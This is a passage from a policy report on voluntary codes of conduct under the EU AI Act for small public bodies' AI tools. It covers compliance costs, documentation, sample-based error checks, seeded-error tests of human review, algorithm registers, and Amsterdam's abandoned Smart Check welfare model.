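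These estimates draw on a study for the Commission led by the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank. The study gave a higher figure of €29,277 per system, or about 17% of the system's value. CEPS researchers later stressed that this figure applied only to a company that was not already doing any of the required work. They also estimated that a new quality management system would cost between €193,000 and €330,000. That one-off expense is the main reason the Center for Data Innovation, another think tank, published a figure of €400,000 for a small company in 2021. Section 2 does not require a quality management system, so the expense is irrelevant to a code limited to that section. All these figures are forecasts based on a draft of the Act, not records of actual spending.

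At the upper end of the Commission's range, the requirements and verification together cost €14,500. A vendor with 200 municipal customers could recover this by charging each of them €72.50. The town that builds a parking assistant for itself would pay the full amount, or about €48 for each of its 300 applications in the first year. The objection is therefore convincing when a small town would have to meet all the requirements, but weaker when it adopts only some of them. If the town spent €1,500 on a log and a yearly test, it would pay €5 per application.

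The authorities that are supposed to encourage the codes could provide some help. Since the Omnibus, Article 95(4) has required them to consider the needs of small and medium-sized companies and small mid-caps. It does not mention small municipalities, although Article 96 requires the Commission to consider the needs of local public authorities in its guidelines.

### Paperwork without effect

Another objection is that providers will produce documents that change nothing. Autischer and colleagues found that the Fraunhofer catalogue gave their assessment a clear structure but could be cumbersome and slow to use. A town might spend weeks on such a catalogue and still not learn how often its tool misreports the distance an applicant can walk. For a low-risk tool, comparing 50 summaries with the original letters may reveal more than writing a long description of the risk management process.

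A provider that sets its own standards can also lower them. Nowak tested whether a compressed version of AllotNet ranked plans for households in the same way as the original. On one predicted outcome, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.77, below the 0.95 required by the test plan. Nowak then lowered the requirement for that outcome to 0.70. Nowak discloses the change, so readers can discount the test, but a less candid provider could report only that the model had passed. The warning by Gasiola and colleagues about "risk hacking" applies here too, even though the provider is not seeking a lower legal class.

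Fixing the measure and the threshold in a contract before the test partly answers this objection, because the vendor then cannot change them alone. A town that builds its own tool could ask someone outside the project to set them. Neither step guarantees that anyone acts on a bad result, and there is little direct evidence on whether voluntary documentation leads to fewer wrong decisions.

### A substitute for binding law

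The last objection is political, because companies can cite their pledges to argue that new rules are unnecessary, and legislatures may be glad to believe them. Green's criticism that human oversight rules can make a doubtful tool seem acceptable could also apply to voluntary codes. Careless providers are the least likely to sign such a code, so the applicants who most need protection may get none.

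A code gives those applicants no rights under the AI Act either. If a town voluntarily logs its taxi scores and then drops the log to save money, a driver cannot use Article 95 to demand that the town restore it. The driver keeps any rights under data protection and administrative law. Where national law allows, the town could also make the safeguard binding by adopting it as a local rule.

Voluntary records could also contribute to binding rules. The Commission must evaluate the effectiveness of the codes by 2 August 2028 and every three years after that, and it reviews Annex III every year. If towns tested their licence tools and showed how often the tools wrongly marked applicants as unreliable, the Commission would have evidence for adding this use to Annex III. Good results could equally lead it to conclude that the towns need no new rules, although towns willing to publish their tests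 are unlikely to be typical.

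## Voluntary documentation and monitoring in practice

Suppose the town runs only the version of its parking assistant that summarises doctors' letters, and two case handlers use it for 300 applications a year. Most of the useful voluntary safeguards then require only a few pages of documentation and a few working days a year. The documents should let an outsider compare the tool with the town's description of it, and the monitoring should reveal errors that no applicant complains about.

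### What to write down

The statement of purpose should name the task, the users and the uses that the town rules out. For example, the assistant summarizes doctors' letters for case handlers in the permit office, and staff may not ask it whether an applicant qualifies or use it for social assistance claims. The town can test an exclusion by having a colleague ask the assistant every few months whether an applicant qualifies and see if it answers.

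The Act requires a written assessment only for exempt tools, but a dated classification note is also worth writing when a provider believes Annex III does not list the use. If the town had decided that a disabled parking permit is not an essential benefit, the note would give the reasons. It should also name the guidance the town relied on, so that a successor knows what to recheck when the Commission adopts its final guidelines.

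For a commercial language model, the town can record the vendor, the exact model version, the instructions it gives the model and the documents the model processes, but it cannot list the training data. A provider that trains its own scoring model should record which past cases it used and who decided what counted as a correct outcome.

Test results need to be reported by kind of case, because an average can hide a kind that the tool nearly always gets wrong. In Yorke's experiment with parliamentary questions, each of the eight set-ups matched the human coders on about 70% of the questions. But on the 60 questions about public lands, 440 of the set-ups' 480 labels differed from the coders' choice. The town could report errors separately for men and women, for handwritten and typed letters, and for conditions that vary from day to day.

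A list of known failures helps case handlers more than an accuracy figure does. If they know that the assistant tends to turn a range of distances into a single number, they can look for the range in the letter.

The change log records each new model version, instruction or threshold, with the date, the person who approved it and the tests repeated. Yorke's own study shows the problem with incomplete records. The raw outputs were lost when a cloud environment was deleted, and labels and scores survived for only eight of the 17 set-ups. Five months later, Yorke repeated one set-up using a model name that does not specify the version, so nobody can tell how much of the difference between the two rounds came from the set-ups and how much from changes to the model.

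### What an accuracy score leaves out

A vendor can raise its reported accuracy without improving the tool by leaving difficult cases out of the test. When Yorke kept only the questions on which all eight set-ups agreed, the main set-up's accuracy rose from 69.6% to 79.0% with no labels changed. The selection removed 291 of 1,199 questions, including half of those on public lands. An office should therefore ask how many cases the vendor excluded and why.

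Yorke also analysed 37 UK and EU documents on AI in public services. The documents call for testing and human oversight but leave many choices of measures and thresholds to providers and public bodies. They do not consistently call for reports on unstable answers or excluded cases. In one UK testing framework, the example threshold is that reviewers find more than 80% of sampled outputs acceptable. For summaries of medical evidence, that would allow almost one unacceptable summary in five. Offices need some freedom to choose measures and thresholds, since a wrong label on a building file usually matters less than a wrong walking distance, but they should set the threshold before the test.

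Yorke proposes a short assurance record. It would state the intended use and why errors matter there, the version tested, the cases included and excluded, changes in individual answers as well as averages, the rule for human review, the person responsible and the triggers for action. It would also list what nobody has tested, which takes almost no effort but which vendors have little reason to volunteer. It is unknown whether such a record leads to better decisions, and the experiment behind it covers only one task and one older model.

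### How many outputs to check

Before drawing a sample, the office has to define what counts as a serious error. For the parking assistant, this could be any change or omission that affects whether the applicant appears able to walk 100 metres. A colleague then picks cases at random, reads each doctor's letter before the summary, and compares the two.

If a benefit office checks 300 random summaries and finds no serious error, the 95% upper bound on the true error rate is still about 1%. At an error rate of p, the chance of finding no errors in 300 summaries is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.0099. Dividing 3 by the sample size gives nearly the same bound. In an office with 20,000 claims a year, an error rate just below 1% would mean almost 200 serious errors.

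If the office finds 12 errors in 400 summaries, it estimates an error rate of 3%. The 95% Wilson confidence interval is 1.7% to 5.2%, or about 340 to 1,040 claims a year.

| Random sample | Serious errors | Estimate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 0% | up to 9.5% |
| 50 | 0 | 0% | up to 5.8% |
| 300 | 0 | 0% | up to 1.0% |
| 400 | 12 | 3.0% | 1.7% to 5.2% |

The first row matters for tests by group. If only 30 of the 300 summaries concern applicants from a minority, finding no errors still does not rule out an error rate of 9.5% in that group. To learn more, the office would have to draw an additional sample from the group. The town receives only 300 applications a year, so it would be simpler for a colleague to check every summary. At six minutes each, this would take about 30 hours.

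The office should include undisputed outputs in its sample, since applicants and case handlers rarely dispute an omission they cannot see. If the tool flags files, the office also has to check some unflagged ones, because checking only flagged files shows how often the flags are wrong but not how many cases the tool missed.

### What a low override rate means

For each case, the log should record the tool version, the input, the output, any change by the case handler and the final decision. If the input contains health data, a reference to the letter in the file is better than a second copy in the log.

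An office can use such a log to calculate how often case handlers override the tool, but not how often the tool is wrong. Suppose they override 100 of 10,000 outputs, or 1%. The tool may be wrong in about 1% of cases, with staff catching nearly every error, or in 10% of cases, with staff catching one error in ten, perhaps because of automation bias.

An authority can use seeded errors to tell the two situations apart. A senior colleague copies 40 closed cases, changes the names, plants one decisive error in each output and mixes the copies into the normal workload. She removes them before any letter goes out.

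| | Accurate tool, attentive staff | Poor tool, inattentive staff |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides in 10,000 cases | 100 | 100 |
| Planted errors caught | 36 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| 95% interval for the catch rate | 77% to 96% | 4% to 23% |
| Implied real errors in 10,000 cases | about 110 | about 1,000 |

The last row divides the 100 overrides by the catch rate. This estimate assumes that every override corrected a real error and that the planted errors were as hard to notice as real ones. Planted errors are often easier to notice because the person who invents them wants them to be clearly wrong. An office can reduce this problem by planting real errors found in its sampled checks. It should also tell staff about the tests in advance and report results for the whole office, because ranking individual case handlers would make them defensive.

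The time case handlers spend on review is a rougher measure. If someone approves the summary of a 60-page medical file after 40 seconds, they have not read the file. A long review time is weaker evidence of careful reading, because the case handler may have been on the phone. If managers set a minimum time, staff can meet it by leaving the file open.

Complaints and successful appeals show some errors that reviewers missed. For each successful appeal, the office should record whether the tool contributed to the mistake. A low number of complaints and appeals is weak evidence of quality, since many applicants do not know about the tool or do not appeal.

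### Changes after an update

When a vendor updates its model, the office can run a fixed set of old cases through both versions and read every output that changed. It should first run the old version twice to see how much the outputs vary without an update. In Yorke's experiment, two runs of an unchanged set-up disagreed on 2.78% of labels on average, so a 3% change after an update would not show that the new version behaves differently.

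Comparing separate samples from before and after the update takes much more work than testing both versions on a fixed set of cases. If the error rate doubled from 3% to 6%, samples of 100 cases would typically contain three and six errors, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Even with 400 cases in each sample, the difference between 12 and 24 errors would only just be statistically significant by the usual standard. A fixed set reveals a change sooner because both versions process the same files. However, it cannot show the effect of a new application form or a new kind of applicant, so the office still needs fresh samples from time to time.

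Long-term evidence from tools in use is scarce. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an independent audit of a public employment system, used five years of real decisions to examine disparities between groups and over time. It states that empirical evidence on how deployed public-sector systems behave within their organisations is limited.

### Triggers for reclassification and a person who can stop the tool

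The town should decide in advance which events require it to review its classification note.

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| The vendor or the town adds a function | Compare the new purpose with Annex III before release |
| Another office wants to use the tool | Classify that use separately |
| Staff repeatedly use the tool for an excluded task | Stop that use and check whether the purpose has changed |
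| The Commission adopts its final guidelines or amends Annex III | Rewrite the classification note |
| The error rate or the gap between groups exceeds the agreed limit | Stop the tool and reopen the affected cases |

The town also needs a named person who can stop the tool the same day, without the vendor's consent or a committee meeting. The head of the permit office would be a better choice than the developer, who may find it hard to give up on the project. The UK's transparency records name an accountable role instead of an individual, which makes sense for a public document, but case handlers need a name and a telephone number. They also need to be able to process applications from the original letters, because the office cannot in practice stop the tool if they have forgotten how to work without it.

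### Impact assessments, registers and standards

A provider need not design all of this from scratch, since governments and standards bodies have published several instruments that it can adapt.

| Instrument | Obligation | Result | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fundamental rights impact assessment, Article 27 | Certain deployers of high-risk systems | Assessment of who could suffer harm and what the deployer will do about it | The deployer notifies the market surveillance authority, whose approval it does not need |
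| Dutch algorithm register | Voluntary | Public entry | None required |
| UK transparency standard | Central government departments and certain other public bodies | Public record in two tiers | None |
| Canada's algorithmic impact assessment | Federal departments | Score and impact level | Peer review at higher levels |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Voluntary | Certificate for an organisation's management system | Certification body |

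An Article 27 assessment must describe the process in which the office uses the system, the period and frequency of use, the groups of people affected, the specific risks to them, the human oversight, and the measures to take if a risk materialises, including complaint procedures. The town could cover these in three pages. It might identify people whose walking ability varies from day to day as the group most at risk from a bad summary, and decide that a case handler will telephone the doctor whenever a letter gives a range. Technical documentation often lacks such a plan for the people an error harms. Because a voluntary assessment does not go to an authority, the town would do well to send it to the council or publish it.

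The Canadian Treasury Board's Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers decision support as well as full automation. A department completes a questionnaire whose score places the system in one of four impact levels, and requirements such as peer review and human involvement increase with the level. Unlike Annex III, this method does not depend on a list of uses, so a tool for taxi licences would also receive a level. However, the department answers the questions itself, and strong answers on safeguards reduce the score by 15%. A system that starts at 55% can therefore fall below 50% and move from the third level to the second.

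ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, including its policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal audits. A certificate shows that an outside body has examined this management system, but not how often a particular tool is wrong, so a buyer still needs test results. Certification may help a vendor with 200 municipal customers sell its product, but it would be out of proportion for the town.

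Researchers know most about the registers. The Netherlands opened its national register in December 2022, and it contained 1,507 records by summer 2026, according to *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* by Das and Guha (2026). However, *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Nieuwenhuizen in which more than half of Dutch municipalities had registered nothing and only 5% of entries included a fundamental rights assessment. Oversight bodies and civil society groups found the information of limited use. Nieuwenhuizen still called the registers a "meaningful box-ticking exercise", having found that registration made civil servants think about a system's legal basis, justification and risks.

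Some entries are informative. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) describes one Dutch municipality's entry for a tool that helps caseworkers determine welfare eligibility. The entry covers the datasets, the legal articles the software implements, the caseworkers' discretion and the complaints procedure. Peljto and colleagues point out that the Dutch standard is weaker on data because it has no separate field for training data.

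The UK made its transparency standard mandatory for central government in February 2024. Pi, Li and Singh (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance*, report that the number of records rose from fewer than ten in 2022 to about 80 by 2025, and Das and Guha counted 133 in 2026. An obligation appears to increase uptake even without penalties, though some of the growth may reflect the wider use of AI. Quality is harder to enforce, since no outside body verifies the records and each organisation decides for itself which changes are substantial enough for an update. In a 2022 record on a tool for assessing the risk of domestic abuse, the police listed 46 risk factors and promised an impact assessment before deployment. By 2025 they had neither added the assessment nor updated the record, and Pi and colleagues learned only from other sources that the project was on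 hold.

A longer form may not yield more information. Das and Guha compared registers on 23 possible fields. The US inventory had 21 of them, but on average only 54.9% of the entries in those fields were complete. UK organisations had a shorter form and filled in nearly everything. Only the Dutch and US schemas had a field for risks. A small provider would do better with a ten-question form that it keeps current.

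### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019 to screen applications for social assistance. Until then, caseworkers had picked out suspicious applications for investigators, who can demand bank records and make unannounced home visits. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), more than half of these investigations found no evidence of wrongdoing. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of cases. A comparable tool would now be high-risk under point 5(a), and the city took more precautions than a low-risk tool needs, but few offices have disclosed as much about what their precautions achieved.

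The city chose a glass-box model with 15 variables and left out gender, nationality and age. It trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. Its entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, lists a data protection assessment, a human rights assessment, and training and instructions against automation bias. One employee would check each flag, a second would investigate, and a third would decide on the application.

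Deloitte and the city's privacy bodies approved the project, but the Participation Council, which represented benefit recipients, did not. The council's criticism led the city to drop age and other variables. In March 2022 the council still called for an end to the experiment, because it considered the use of the algorithm disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

The city then had to choose a definition of fairness. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these figures for the original model:

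| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share whom the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants whom it wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share it flagged among those who did not warrant investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants fared worse than Dutch applicants on the first three measures and better on the last. When the true share of applications that warrant investigation differs between groups, a realistic model cannot equalise all four measures across them. The city chose the second measure to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly.

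Before the live pilot, experts reinvestigated applications that the model had flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one. The city then reweighted the training cases. Among applications that had warranted investigation, it gave more weight to those from people with a Western nationality and less to those from people with a non-Western one. It did the reverse for applications that had not warranted investigation. The reweighting removed most of the gap by nationality, but the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew on another measure.

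The city also tested its caseworkers, which offices rarely do, and found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. The model was 20% more accurate than the caseworkers in internal tests, so the city had good reason to go ahead.

In a pilot in the spring and summer of 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model. The bias returned in the opposite direction, with the model wrongly flagging women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than others. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model mostly led to more investigations and was barely better than the old process at finding applications that warranted one. The threshold for flagging was probably too low, because more than half of the training cases had warranted investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people.

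The city's own research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, reports instead that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports' account is better documented because it uses detailed counts, although the city calculated these for the journalists and could not reproduce all of its earlier results.

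The two accounts may be compatible on bias. Suppose that 800 men and 800 women applied, and that the model wrongly flagged 80 of the men and 98 of the women. Women would then be about 22% more likely to be wrongly flagged, but the 95% interval for the difference would be roughly −1 to +5 percentage points, so chance could explain the gap. The real group sizes may have been different, but a pilot of this size could hardly have shown that the model was fair either.

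The project team asked for about 12 more months. Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot in late November 2023, and the council agreed in April 2024. Groot Wassink later said that it would have been very difficult to justify a pilot that showed enormous bias. The project manager accepted that the city could not definitely say that the model did not discriminate. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

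The tests on real applications, with results by group, exposed a problem that the impact assessments and outside approvals had missed. The city could act on the results because it had decided beforehand what the model had to achieve and because an official had the power to end the pilot. Ending it did not make the process fair, however, because the city went back to screening by caseworkers, which its own analysis had found to be biased. According to the Pulitzer Center, the city has postponed a promised report on human bias several times.

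The city has not fully updated its register entry to reflect these events. The entry, last changed in September 2025, marks Smart Check as out of use but still describes the model as better than staff at choosing applications to investigate and fairer on almost all sensitive characteristics. Rotterdam is more open about its own welfare model. In its Dutch Algorithm Register entry, *reexamining benefit recipients*, it admits that it could not rule out bias and has stopped developing an improved version.

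### Which measures to adopt first

No study has compared these measures directly, so any ranking is a judgement. For a small provider with a low-risk tool like the parking assistant, this order seems sensible:

1. Check a random sample of outputs against the source files. Fifty letters take about a day, and this is the likeliest way to find omissions that neither the case handler nor the applicant noticed.
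2. Keep a log that connects each case with the tool version and the output, so that the office can find and reopen the affected cases.
3. Write one page with the purpose, the excluded uses, the classification, the triggers for reviewing it and the name of the person who can stop the tool.
4. Rerun a fixed set of cases after every update.
5. Plant errors once a year if the office relies on human review as a safeguard.
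6. Write a short assessment on the model of Article 27 if people depend on what the office decides.
7. Publish a register entry, provided that someone will keep it current.
8. Consider an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate only if customers ask for one.

Which safeguard should come first depends on the tool. A provider of a tool that scores taxi licence applicants should first compare results across groups of applicants, since unequal treatment is rarely visible in a single file. If the tool only sorts building files, a one-page note and an occasional check of misfiled documents are probably enough.
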